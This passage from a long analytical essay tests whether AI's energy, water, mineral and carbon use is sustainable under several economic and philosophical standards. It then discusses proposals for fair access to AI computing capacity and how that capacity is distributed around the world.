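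The alternative they discuss is a tax on environmental damage. At $100 a tonne, a carbon tax would add about a thousandth of a cent to a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh at the world's average carbon intensity. At the price Willison gives for GPT-6 Luna, an average chat answer of 717 tokens costs about 0.036 cents, so the tax would raise the price by roughly 3%. That increase would hardly change how many questions people ask, but the tax would give power companies a reason to burn less coal and gas. A tax meant to limit AI use would have to be much higher.

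Wiesner and colleagues also suggest reserving the most demanding AI for uses such as cancer research and restricting its use for holiday planning, advertising or entertainment. Someone would have to judge the worth of other people's requests. The restriction could also miss the largest savings, because a short text answer about a holiday uses very little energy, while a medical research project may run thousands of agents. A cap on total energy avoids judging each request, but someone still has to decide how high to set it.

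## What it would mean to use resources sustainably

To cap AI's energy use, a government needs a standard for how much is too much. The word "sustainable", which many people would offer as the standard, doesn't determine an amount by itself. In its plain sense, it describes anything that can continue, and an activity can be unsustainable without being wrong. For example, sprinters can't keep up their speed because their muscles tire.

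Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that anyone who uses "sustainability" as a moral standard has to specify what people should be able to sustain and why, for how long, and how much effort they should make, given their other goals. One person may want to keep a river flowing because a town drinks from it, and another because its wildlife matters for its own sake. The time period also matters, because a plan that supplies the town for 30 years may leave it without water the year after.

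Most research on AI leaves these questions open. Of the 82 publications on AI and sustainability that Owe and Baum examined in 2021, 74 gave no time scale and none specified how much effort people should make toward sustainability. Owe and Baum want to sustain nonhuman life for its own sake and into the very distant future. The standards tested below are less ambitious and mostly concern people over the next decades and centuries.

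Low impact is different from sustainability. An impact is an amount, such as grams of CO2e per answer, and whether that amount is sustainable depends on what should be preserved and for how long. Some air pollution does serious harm today but clears within days, so later generations don't breathe it. A small data centre may have a low impact and still be unsustainable if it draws on an aquifer whose level is already falling. The Brookhaven server emits 22 times less in Norway than in Poland, but that doesn't show that either site is sustainable. Wiesner and colleagues point out that assessors need to know absolute impacts as well as relative efficiency.

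Van Wynsberghe (2021) draws a second distinction in *Sustainable AI*. "AI for sustainability" means using AI to reach an environmental or social goal, such as cleaner energy, while the "sustainability of AI" concerns the resources used to develop and run AI. She argues that nobody can achieve the first without addressing the second. This is sound as a rule of accounting, since a system's claimed savings mean little until someone subtracts the resources it uses. The claim is too strong if it means that every useful system must have a small footprint, because a system could save far more than it uses.

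Her main example is the mistaken 284-tonne estimate, which she presents as the emissions from training a single model, but her distinction doesn't depend on it.

In *The Problem of Sustainable AI*, Schütze (2024) rejects the concept, arguing that it serves powerful companies by presenting a technical fix for the climate crisis while leaving the economic system as it is. This may explain why companies like the term, but it doesn't establish that any particular use of resources is excessive. To show that, critics also need a standard for how much use is too much.

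### The needs of later generations

The best-known definition of sustainable development is in *Our Common Future*, the 1987 United Nations report by the World Commission on Environment and Development, usually called the Brundtland report. Development is sustainable if it meets people's needs today "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The commission gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor. It also required that, at a minimum, development not endanger the atmosphere, waters, soils and living beings that support life.

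The commission accepted that people will use up some minerals and fossil fuels, but asked them to do so slowly enough that acceptable substitutes become available before a resource runs out. Machine learning probably meets this condition for copper, because it accounts for a very small share of demand and aluminium can replace copper in many power cables. It is less clear whether it does so for metals produced in small quantities, such as gallium. Substitutes for fossil fuels already exist for generating electricity, and the more urgent problem is what burning these fuels does to the atmosphere.

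Generating electricity for data centres emits roughly 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4% of the 42 billion tonnes that people emit in total. That amount alone would not stop future generations from meeting their needs, though the world's total might. The Brundtland definition has no rule for assigning part of a shared danger to one industry, so we can't use it to decide whether data centres' emissions are sustainable.

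The priority for the poor also applies to people alive now, so AI would violate it by taking turbines, transformers or investment that people without electricity would otherwise have received. Van Wynsberghe objects that about 600 million people lacked modern electricity while companies trained AI to play board games. Supplying each of them with 100 kWh a year, enough for lights, a phone and a fan, would take 60 TWh, less than the roughly 70 TWh by which data centres' electricity use rose in 2025. This comparison is not evidence that AI took equipment or investment from them, because switching off servers in Virginia would not have lit homes in a village without power lines.

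The definition also sets a low standard. Owe and Baum repeat a critic's warning that a society could satisfy it while living at subsistence level for ever. They therefore treat sustainability as a minimum and think people should aim to leave later generations much more than they need.

### Replacing what we use up

Economists have a more exact definition, called weak sustainability, that goes beyond basic needs. Solow (1992), in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, argues that we owe later generations no particular resource, apart from rare exceptions such as Yosemite, but must preserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". On this view, a country may burn all its oil if it leaves enough machines, knowledge and skills for each later generation to be able to live at least as well as the one before.

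What it means to use resources sustainably depends on whether other inputs can replace them. Solow assumes that labour, machines and renewable resources can always replace some of an exhaustible resource, though at a rising cost. Without that assumption, he writes, the economy might be like a watch that people can wind only once.

The usual model makes the assumption precise:

output = K^a × R^b

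K is the stock of produced capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and a and b measure how much each contributes to output. R has to shrink towards zero because the resource is finite. *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000) cites Solow's earlier proof that consumption can still stay level forever if a is larger than b, because growing capital then makes up for the shrinking resource.

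Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, worked out how much a society has to invest. It should put all the rent from the resource into produced capital:

investment = (price − cost of extracting the last unit) × amount extracted

Suppose a country sells a million tonnes of ore at $100 a tonne, and the last tonne costs $60 to extract. It should invest the $40 difference on every tonne, or $40 million in total. In Hartwick's model, consumption per person stays constant if the country always does this and prices are efficient.

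Asheim and Buchholz warn against using the rule as a test of sustainability, because a society may follow it for some years while consuming more than it can maintain. Their proof also assumes that population and technology stay constant and that every kind of capital has a correct market price. The last condition fails for the climate, since most emitters pay little or nothing for the damage. An AI company's profits therefore can't show that it has left enough for future generations, and someone has to estimate the damage separately.

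### The price of 350 million tonnes

The IEA projects that data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that an extra tonne emitted in 2020 does $190 of damage, counting effects on health, farming, property and energy use over the following centuries:

350 million tonnes × $190 = $66.5 billion a year

The price depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which an economist reduces the value of future damage. At 2%, $100 of damage that occurs a century from now counts as $100 ÷ 1.02^100, or $13.80. The agency calculated the price at three rates.

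| Discount rate | Value now of $100 of damage in 100 years | Price per tonne | Damage from 350 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $22.60 | $340 | $119 billion |
| 2% | $13.80 | $190 | $66.5 billion |
| 2.5% | $8.50 | $120 | $42 billion |

A change of one percentage point in the discount rate thus changes the total cost almost threefold. The price also rises with the year of emission, because later emissions do their damage in a warmer climate and a larger economy. At 2%, the agency gives $230 for 2030 and $270 for 2040. A price of about $250 would suit emissions in 2035 better and raise the total to $87.5 billion.

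Economists usually build the discount rate from two parts:

discount rate = impatience + (growth in consumption × sensitivity)

Impatience means caring less about people's welfare because they live later. Sensitivity measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people become richer. If impatience is zero, growth is 2% and sensitivity is one, the discount rate is 2%. Solow thinks that no generation should count for more than another, and he calls discounting later people's welfare "a concession to human weakness". A rate that comes entirely from growth does not discount their welfare, but it is only as reliable as the growth forecast.

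For one user, the climate damage is tiny. At the world's average carbon intensity and $190 a tonne, a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh causes 0.002 cents of damage, and an agent's task that uses 100 Wh causes about 0.8 cents. Most users would gladly pay that much, so the benefits of AI to its users probably far exceed its climate damage.

Weak sustainability requires AI to compensate later people, because they bear most of the damage while today's users get the benefits. A funny video, for example, leaves later people nothing. By Hartwick's reasoning, AI has to add at least $66.5 billion a year to the wealth they inherit. If people invest a quarter of any extra income, AI would have to raise the world's output by $266 billion a year, about 0.24% of the present total of roughly $110 trillion.

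AI could well do this. The IEA's estimate that AI-driven growth could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% implies that output would grow by more than 0.24%. The extra growth would also cause emissions, and 1% of the world's energy emissions is about 380 million tonnes, more than the data centres themselves emit. But if output also rose by 1%, people would invest an extra $275 billion, while the total damage would be $139 billion.

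The calculation rests on several disputable premises, one of which is that the extra investment lasts. Technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital in 2025, much of it on servers that may be scrap within a decade, so future generations will inherit little of that hardware. A new medicine or a better way to make cement would last much longer.

The investment also has to benefit the people who suffer the damage. Greater wealth in California doesn't compensate a farmer in Bangladesh whose land floods unless someone pays the farmer. The $190 covers only carbon dioxide and includes nothing for a town's groundwater, the metals in the servers or the emissions from making them. Machine learning may meet the weak standard, but only if AI produces lasting wealth, that wealth is shared, and money can make up for what a warmer climate destroys.

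### Keeping natural capital intact

Supporters of strong sustainability reject the last of those premises. Daly (1990), in *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development*, argues that tools and materials mostly work together and can't replace each other. A builder with three times as many saws still can't build a house with half the wood. A better saw wastes less wood, but the saving is small. If natural resources limit production, people have to maintain them separately, however much other wealth they create.

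Daly's rules for doing so are:

- People should harvest renewable resources no faster than they regenerate.
- They should emit waste no faster than ecosystems can absorb it.
- They should use up non-renewable resources no faster than they create renewable substitutes.

Strictly speaking, nobody can preserve a non-renewable resource except by never using it. Daly therefore calls the last rule "quasi-sustainable". He takes from the economist Salah El Serafy a way to divide the income from a mine or an oil well. The owner spends part of it and invests the rest in a renewable substitute that will provide the same spending money after the mine closes:

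share to invest = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^n

Here r is the substitute's annual growth rate and n is the number of years until the resource runs out. Suppose a mine earns $100 million a year after costs for 30 years and the substitute grows by 3% a year. The owner has to invest $41 million a year (41%) and can spend the other $59 million. After 30 years the fund holds about $1.96 billion, and its 3% return provides $59 million a year indefinitely.

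For machine learning, the waste rule is the hardest to satisfy. Daly pointed out in 1990 that people will reach the limit of how much carbon dioxide nature can absorb long before they run out of coal. Oceans, forests and soils absorb only about half of the carbon dioxide people now emit. Data centres that run on coal and gas add to the excess, and AI computing is one of the fastest-growing parts of their electricity use. Machine learning fails this rule unless someone permanently removes as much carbon as it emits.

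Corporate contracts for new wind and solar farms come close to satisfying the depletion rule, because they pair the use of fossil fuel with investment in a substitute. However, in the IEA projection mentioned earlier, renewables supply less than half of data centres' extra electricity through 2035, and gas generation for them keeps rising. On that path, the industry fails the depletion rule for fossil fuels. A single company could still meet it by financing enough new renewable power, but it would continue to break the waste rule for as long as its electricity came from gas.

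Copper and tantalum have no renewable substitutes. Daly accepts that one material can replace another, such as aluminium for copper, and recycling can stretch the supply. But documented recycling would recover only about a fifth of the metal in electronic waste, and even recovering 90% each time would leave less than half of the original metal after seven generations of hardware. Machine learning therefore probably fails the rule for metals, though we have no separate figures for AI hardware.

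Water is renewable, so the harvest rule applies to it, separately in each basin. If rain adds ten billion litres a year to an aquifer and farms and homes already pump 9.5 billion, a data centre that consumes another billion pushes total use above the limit. In a wetter basin, the same data centre would stay within the limit. Fewer than a third of operators measure their water efficiency, so nobody can say how much of the industry meets the rule.

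Solow would object that leaving the world exactly as we found it is neither possible nor desirable. Daly (2006) replies that we can't leave well-being to later generations. We can leave them things and, to a lesser degree, knowledge, but he argues that what they do with these is up to them. This is a good objection to a standard that measures well-being, but a weaker one to Solow's, which concerns the capacity to produce it. Knowledge is also the strongest part of the case for AI, because a discovery doesn't wear out and any number of people can use it.

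The disagreement between weak and strong sustainability is easier to settle one resource at a time. Coal is easy to replace as a fuel, since a solar panel produces the same electricity. No machine can yet replace a stable climate for the whole world, or an aquifer for a poor farming district. Weak sustainability is therefore a reasonable standard for fuels and common metals, but strong sustainability is better for the climate and groundwater.

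The Doughnut, a framework that combines minimum social conditions with environmental limits, shows gains and losses separately. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. In this scenario, better-targeted farming reduces fertiliser pollution, while data centres increase water use and emissions. The scenario is not evidence of what AI will do, but it shows how improvements in education could mask a worsening climate in a single overall score.

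### A share of the remaining carbon budget

Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, warming depends mainly on the total that people ever emit. Scientists can therefore estimate a carbon budget, which is how much more the world can emit before warming reaches a given level. In 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated that the budget from the start of 2026 was 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, these budgets would last about 4, 12 and 25 years.

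Scientists can estimate the budget, but deciding how much of it should go to data centres requires a rule of fairness. The table applies four such rules to the 1.7°C budget, assuming that data centres' emissions rise steadily from 175 million tonnes in 2025 to 350 million in 2035 and then stay level.

| Rule for dividing the budget | Data centres' share | Billion tonnes | Runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
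| Present share of emissions | 0.42% | 2.2 | 2034 |
| Present share of electricity, at the world's average carbon intensity | 0.50% | 2.6 | 2035 |
| Equal shares per person, with 1% of each spent on data centres | 1% | 5.3 | 2043 |
| Share of economic output, if that is 2% | 2% | 10.5 | 2058 |

If the remaining carbon budget is divided in proportion to present emissions, every activity gets 12.5 years' worth of its 2025 emissions, so the test can be applied to AI alone without knowing its total emissions. If electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples by 2030, as the IEA expects, and the carbon intensity of that electricity doesn't change, the data centres will use up their allowance in 2031. This way of dividing the budget favours whoever already pollutes most and is harsh on a new industry.

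Dividing by economic output is much more generous, but the 2% in the table is only an assumption. Almost every large business uses data centres, so data-centre owners could claim credit for a lot of output. Companies would also argue about whether a bank's profits should be attributed to the bank or to its computers.

Equal shares per person are easier to defend, and they let people decide what their emissions are for. Data centres now emit about 21 kilograms a year per person worldwide, or 1% of the two-tonne annual limit mentioned at the start, but that average hides large differences between users. Asking a chatbot twenty short questions a day emits less than a kilogram a year. A heavy user who gives agents 24 tasks a day, at 100 Wh each, emits about 250 kilograms over 240 working days, an eighth of the limit.

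Two other rules would leave AI much less of the carbon budget. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished emissions that people need for subsistence from those that come from luxuries, and argued that the poor should not have to give up subsistence emissions so that the rich can keep their luxuries. By that rule, an AI system that helps to diagnose tuberculosis has a strong claim on the budget and one that makes advertisements has almost none. Under the other rule, governments would require the quickest cuts where they cost least. Electricity is cheaper to clean up than aviation or cement, so data centres would have to stop using fossil power early.

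The temperature limit matters as much as the rule. Even the 2% share runs out in 2037 under the 1.5°C budget, while the present-emissions share lasts until 2040 under the 2°C budget. Every version eventually requires emissions to fall to about zero, but the IEA expects data centres' emissions to double by 2035. The industry could still stay within a generous share if it cut emissions quickly after that. Including the emissions from making hardware, which these figures leave out, would bring each date forward.

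### What a fair agreement would require

These standards describe what people might preserve for future generations, but not why they have a duty to do so. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls based this duty on a fair agreement. He imagined people choosing a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to. They would want earlier generations to have saved for them, but they would not want to demand a severe sacrifice from any generation, because it could be their own.

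Rawls concluded that people who didn't know which generation they belonged to would agree on a "just savings principle". Each generation saves according to its means until society can support just institutions, such as fair courts and equal basic liberties. After that, each generation only has to maintain what makes those institutions possible. Savings include knowledge and culture as well as machines. Rawls rejected giving people less weight merely because they live later.

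Unlike Solow's, this principle allows a very rich generation to leave its successors somewhat poorer, as long as their institutions remain just. But it is stricter than Solow's in another way, because no amount of wealth can make up for a climate that causes those institutions to collapse. Nobody can say how much data centres' 0.4% of emissions adds to that risk, so the principle gives a reason to limit emissions but no figure for machine learning.

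Rawls later added that people should follow a savings rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. Most people today would probably want the nineteenth century to have industrialised, even with coal, since it had few alternatives. They would be less forgiving if their ancestors had burned coal when wind and solar power were available. By that reasoning, building a gas plant for AI now needs a stronger justification than building a coal-fired mill did in 1850. Launching a product slightly earlier would not be enough, though speeding up medical research might be.

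### One industry among many

Critics of all these tests can argue that only a whole economy can be sustainable or unsustainable. Solow himself defined a sustainable path for a nation. If data centres emit more while steelworks and power companies cut their emissions by more than that increase, total emissions fall, and on this view it makes no sense to call the data centres unsustainable.

The objection holds for weak sustainability and carbon budgets, which allow one activity to make up for another. It is much weaker for local limits, because nothing a steelworks does in another country can refill an aquifer in Arizona. Environmental rules can also apply to a single project. In *Sustainability*, Goodland states Daly's waste rule for "a project or action", whose emissions must stay within what the local environment can absorb. Heilinger, an ethicist at RWTH Aachen University, proposes criteria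 for assessing whether a single AI application is sustainable.

Even where trade-offs are legitimate, if one industry exceeds its share of emissions, another has to cut its own by the same amount. About 240 activities the size of data centres would account for all human emissions. If each were excused because it is a small part of the total, the total would never fall. It is therefore fair for an industry to exceed its share if it can point to a real reduction elsewhere that would not otherwise have happened. This is as hard to prove as any other claim about avoided emissions.

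### If later people are richer

Economic growth is another reason to doubt that we owe future generations much. If income per person grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century. Asking today's poor to save for them would transfer wealth from the poor to the rich. Rawls would agree that a struggling society shouldn't make large sacrifices for prosperous descendants.

Most heavy users of AI are not poor, though, and climate change will harm some people who are. If someone now lives on $1,000 a year and incomes grow sevenfold, their descendants will have about $7,000, still far less than a typical programmer in California earns today. A growth forecast also can't justify damage that might prevent the growth. This is a particular problem if the forecast relies on AI, because AI's benefits are then counted twice, once as a reason to build data centres and again as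 a reason to discount the harm they do.

A person who floods a neighbour's house should pay for the damage even if the neighbour is rich, and future generations may likewise be owed compensation even if they are richer than we are. Their expected wealth is a good reason to use a discount rate above zero for damage that money can repair, but not to ignore damage that money can't repair or to assume that the people harmed will be the rich ones.

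### People who would not otherwise exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a deeper difficulty, which he called the non-identity problem. A government might choose between expanding data centres rapidly on gas power and expanding them more slowly on wind power. Its choice would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

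Suppose the government chooses gas, and people in 2200 live in a hotter world but still have lives worth living. They can't say that wind power would have made them better off, because they would not have existed if the government had chosen it. If an act is wrong only when it makes a particular person worse off, the government seems to have wronged nobody.

Many of the people at risk are already alive, which partly answers the problem that today's choices affect who will be born. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. No decision about data centres can now change who that child is, but this year's emissions will warm the planet throughout the child's life. The problem applies fully only to people born later.

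Parfit thought that we should reject the premise that a wrong needs a particular victim. In his view, if two policies would lead to different people being born, but the same number of them, the outcome is worse under the policy that leaves people worse off. The standards tested here compare generations in the same way. Solow's is met if people in 2200, whoever they turn out to be, can live as well as those before them. This view means accepting a duty that we owe to no identifiable person, which some philosophers find strange.

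Others reply that a policy can violate someone's rights even if that person owes their existence to it. A woman born beside a poisoned river still has a claim to clean water, although she is glad to be alive. Either reply is enough to preserve the duty. Parfit's own answer is harder to apply when policies also change how many people will live, because then we have to compare populations of different sizes.

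### The verdict by standard

The results below apply to data centres as a whole because nobody publishes AI's share. The missing figure hardly affects how Daly's waste rule applies, since any unabsorbed emissions break the rule, but it matters for budgets and damage costs.

| Standard | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brundtland, depletion | Passes for copper, unknown for scarcer metals | Substitutes arriving in time |
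| Brundtland, atmosphere | No verdict | A rule for dividing a shared danger |
| Weak sustainability | Passes on disputed premises | Lasting benefits that reach those harmed |
| Strong, waste and fossil fuels | Fails | Little dispute while coal and gas supply so much of the power |
| Strong, minerals | Probably fails | Recovery rates for AI hardware |
| Strong, water | Varies by site, no verdict overall | Withdrawals and recharge in each basin |
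| Carbon budget | Fails by present share, may pass under generous rules | The dividing rule and the temperature limit |
| Just savings | No verdict | The risk that emissions pose to just institutions |

A company that calls its AI sustainable and a critic who disagrees could both be right, if the company means the weak standard and the critic means the strong one. More measurement would settle the question for water and minerals, where the missing facts are physical. It would not be enough for weak sustainability or the carbon budget, which also depend on who should bear a loss and who should receive a share of the budget.

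## Who will have access, now and later

A limit on data centres' emissions would not determine who gets to use AI. People can have or lack access to the resources AI consumes, to AI services, and to the means of building AI, such as accelerators, data and skilled staff. A nurse with a free chatbot account has access to a service but lacks the means to build one. A village near a data centre may lose groundwater without gaining access to AI services or the means to build them.

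A trained model can be copied without being used up. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, cite Meta's count of more than 350 million downloads of its Llama models between February 2023 and July 2024. But the electricity and chip time that one person uses are no longer available to anyone else.

### The case for a civil right

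*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal right that would guarantee citizens fair access to AI services today and limit AI's energy use to protect the living conditions of later generations.

One premise is that people increasingly need AI to take part in society, because schools, employers, health services and public offices are adopting it and people without it will lose opportunities. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that human rights can entitle people to a technology that is necessary or especially important for something like health or education, but that AI doesn't yet meet this condition for most uses. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that some models will become so basic that excluding people from them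 violates human rights. It also notes critics' concerns about how new human rights affect existing law. The premise is therefore a forecast, and governments have some control over whether it comes true, for example by continuing to accept paper forms in public offices.

Crowcroft and colleagues also argue that the public has a claim on AI because developers train it on knowledge the public produced. They compare AI to a public library and point out that patents and copyrights expire. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that people who draw on humanity's shared store of knowledge should give something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't owe payment for a benefit they merely happen to receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

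The reply is convincing, but it supports a right to benefit from AI, not a right to a particular service. People could also benefit through taxes or cheaper medicines. A textbook author also relies on centuries of public knowledge and may still charge for the book. The expiry of patents and copyrights won't necessarily make the leading models public either, because companies keep the parameters secret and can do so indefinitely.

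Another premise is that existing law protects neither access nor resources. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but gives citizens no right to use AI. The United States has a patchwork of rules, and a 2021 recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, calls for equitable access but isn't binding. This is a fair description of AI law, but other laws partly address both access and resources. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of science, and the EU caps emissions from power stations, including those that supply data centres.

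### 88 billion requests a second

The remaining premise is that scarce energy and network capacity will shrink access. Crowcroft and colleagues support it with a thought experiment about AI built into phone apps. They start with seven billion mobile subscriptions, assume that 70% are for smartphones and that 30% of those use AI, and give each phone a peak rate of 60 requests a second:

7 billion × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.47 billion users

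1.47 billion × 60 per second = 88 billion requests per second

They don't convert this into energy. If each request used 0.24 Wh, like Google's median text prompt, the power required would be:

88 billion per second × 0.24 Wh × 3,600 seconds per hour = 76 trillion watts

That is 76 terawatts, almost 24 times the world's average electricity use of 3.2 terawatts in 2025. Each user would need 52 kilowatts, enough to run six servers like the one at Brookhaven.

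The requests therefore can't be ordinary chatbot prompts. Sixty a second is a peak rate, and the calculation assumes that every phone reaches it at once. Apps might make many tiny requests in the background, for example to predict the next word, but these take far less energy and can often run on the phone. If 88 billion requests a second had to fit within the 950 TWh that the IEA projects all data centres will use in 2030, each could use only 1.2 joules, roughly what an A100 uses to write one token.

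Actual demand is much lower. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and around a billion users. About half of its computing that year went to inference, or roughly one watt per user. If each of the 1.47 billion phone users made 100 requests a day at 0.24 Wh each, the requests would use 13 TWh a year, less than 3% of data centres' electricity use in 2025.

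Crowcroft and colleagues also write that an AI search may use up to a thousand times as much energy as a conventional one. Their source is a 2023 page on a question-and-answer forum. Using the old figure of 0.3 Wh for a web search, the upper limit would be 300 Wh, which is more than a thousand times what Google measured for a text prompt.

### Is access shrinking?

Even without such extreme demand, access could shrink if use grows faster than capacity. TechSpot reported in 2026 that use per person was growing faster than the number of users, and that job candidates at OpenAI were asking how much computing power they would get. AI companies already ration their services through usage limits and charge more for better models. The IEA expects a shortage of fast memory until at least the end of 2027, which will also limit supply.

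But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. Energy per task has also fallen steeply, so the same electricity can serve many more simple requests.

Prices have fallen too. At the GPT-6 Luna price used earlier, twenty average chat answers cost about 0.7 cents. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. For someone with exactly $3, those answers would cost about a quarter of one per cent of a day's income. A phone and an internet connection would cost far more.

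The scarcity premise is therefore weak for short text answers, which have become cheaper and easier to get. It is more plausible for agents and long reasoning, which can use hundreds of times as much energy. Even for these uses, access may become more unequal without shrinking, as people who can pay get more of the best models while everyone else's service improves more slowly. Crowcroft and colleagues also worry about this, because a person who buys better AI could overtake someone who spent years learning a skill.

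### How the right would work

Under the proposal, a public body would share out AI capacity much as a grid operator balances electricity. Crowcroft and colleagues suggest three possible fairness rules, which they don't define but which have standard meanings in network engineering:

- Max-min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible before giving anyone else more.
- Proportional fairness lets one user's allocation fall if the others gain more in percentage terms.
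- Weighted fairness gives some users a larger claim than others.

Suppose two users share 1,000 Wh. One asks questions that take 0.24 Wh each, and the other, a hospital, gives an agent tasks that take 100 Wh each.

| Rule | Questions | Agent tasks | Hospital's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, by number of requests | 10 | 10 | 99.8% |
| Proportional | 2,083 | 5 | 50% |
| Proportional, with triple weight for the hospital | 1,042 | 7.5 | 75% |

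If both users get the same number of requests, the hospital gets nearly all the energy. Applying max-min fairness to energy instead would give each user half, as proportional fairness does. A law would therefore have to specify both what it divides and which rule it uses.

Managers of public research computers face a similar problem. In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study it on shared computers in the UK, using ideas from game theory, transport economics and computer scheduling. They argue that the way institutions allocate scarce computing, as well as the amount available, has become decisive for research productivity.

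The right would also require detailed measurement of AI's energy use and set thresholds for individual users and for the total. Crowcroft and colleagues give no numbers for these thresholds. To set the total, a government would need a standard such as a share of the carbon budget, and different rules for dividing that budget give very different totals. The proposal also doesn't settle whether the energy limit or adequate access should take priority if the limit leaves too little energy for that access.

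One technical proposal is an "AI Delivery Network", modelled on the networks that store copies of popular videos near viewers. Local nodes in places such as schools and hospitals would answer simple requests and pass any they couldn't answer to larger machines. The nodes would exchange key-value caches, the interim results a model stores after reading a text, so that another machine wouldn't have to process the same text again. The nodes could also run where there is surplus renewable power.

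Reusing these results can save energy, as the A100 measurements showed. But a cache normally works only with the model that produced it, and the model must still write each answer, which takes most of the energy in ordinary chat. Most people ask a chatbot different questions, so they can't share one answer the way thousands of viewers can share one copy of a video.

Small nodes would also have fewer requests to batch than large data centres, and usually a higher PUE. The network could help people with poor connections, but it might use more energy per answer. Crowcroft and colleagues call it a "strawman architecture", a rough first design, and report no measurements or simulations of it.

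### Wider access and lower impact

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of two kinds of awareness, and their framework, Climate and Resource Aware Machine Learning (CARAML), requires both. Climate awareness means recognising AI's environmental impact. Resource awareness means recognising the costs and missing infrastructure that keep people from developing AI, not using resources efficiently. In their classification, research on efficient models is often climate aware but not resource aware, while the reverse is often true of efforts to include more people.

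One of their two examples of the conflict is that requiring data centres to run on clean power imposes a "double penalty" on poorer countries, which lack both computing capacity and the clean electricity to run it. The penalty is real where the grid is unreliable or absent. But their chart shows a renewable share of 23% in Africa and 27% in North America, so a lack of renewables alone can't explain why North America has so many more data centres.

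The other example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while a comparable Llama model from Meta took 30.8 million. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that this efficiency widened access but caused a rebound, as more people used the models and reasoning models became popular. It isn't clear how much of the growth came from efficiency, because people may have chosen DeepSeek for its quality or its free app, and OpenAI had already released a reasoning model.

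The size of the conflict depends on which services people can use. Twenty text questions a day for everyone on Earth, at 0.24 Wh each, would use about 14 TWh a year, or 3% of data centres' electricity use in 2025. One agent task a day for everyone, at 100 Wh, would use about 300 TWh a year, or 62%. A government could therefore guarantee basic text services with little effect on the climate, but not unlimited use of agents.

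CARAML makes recommendations for groups ranging from individual researchers to international bodies. Researchers would judge models by performance relative to the resources used and register large experiments in advance, which would help others avoid repeating them. The industry would accept a cap on AI's total emissions. Governments would turn calls for a "right to compute" into a "Right to Sustainable Compute". Each measure depends on the other, because a cap alone could leave the remaining capacity to whoever pays most, and the right could raise emissions if there were no cap. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues don't say how high the cap should be or how much computing each person or country should get.

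### Who has the computing capacity

Estimates of who has AI computing capacity may refer to where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, which converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Group | Share of the world's AI computing capacity | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Location, chips since 2022 |
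| China | About 10% | Location, chips since 2022 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Ownership, end of 2025 |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Ownership, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | Use, end of 2025 |
| Five leading AI developers together | Probably under half | Use, end of 2025 |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and draw on customs records and domestic production. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's separate data on chip purchases. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap between the two Chinese figures. Ownership has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the five American companies had 63%.

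Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though most don't specialise in AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford research that found only 32 countries host the kind of data centre that advanced AI development needs.

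Organizations and researchers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and a researcher in Kenya can rent an accelerator in Virginia. The obstacle is often the price. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million and training the comparable Llama model would cost $62 million, excluding failed experiments. Renting from abroad also leaves the customer dependent on a foreign company and its government.

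### Compute inequality as a research problem

Most researchers can't afford the largest experiments. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the computation used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and raises the question of whether outside scientists can still examine the resulting models. If only a few companies can repeat an experiment, the public has to trust their results.

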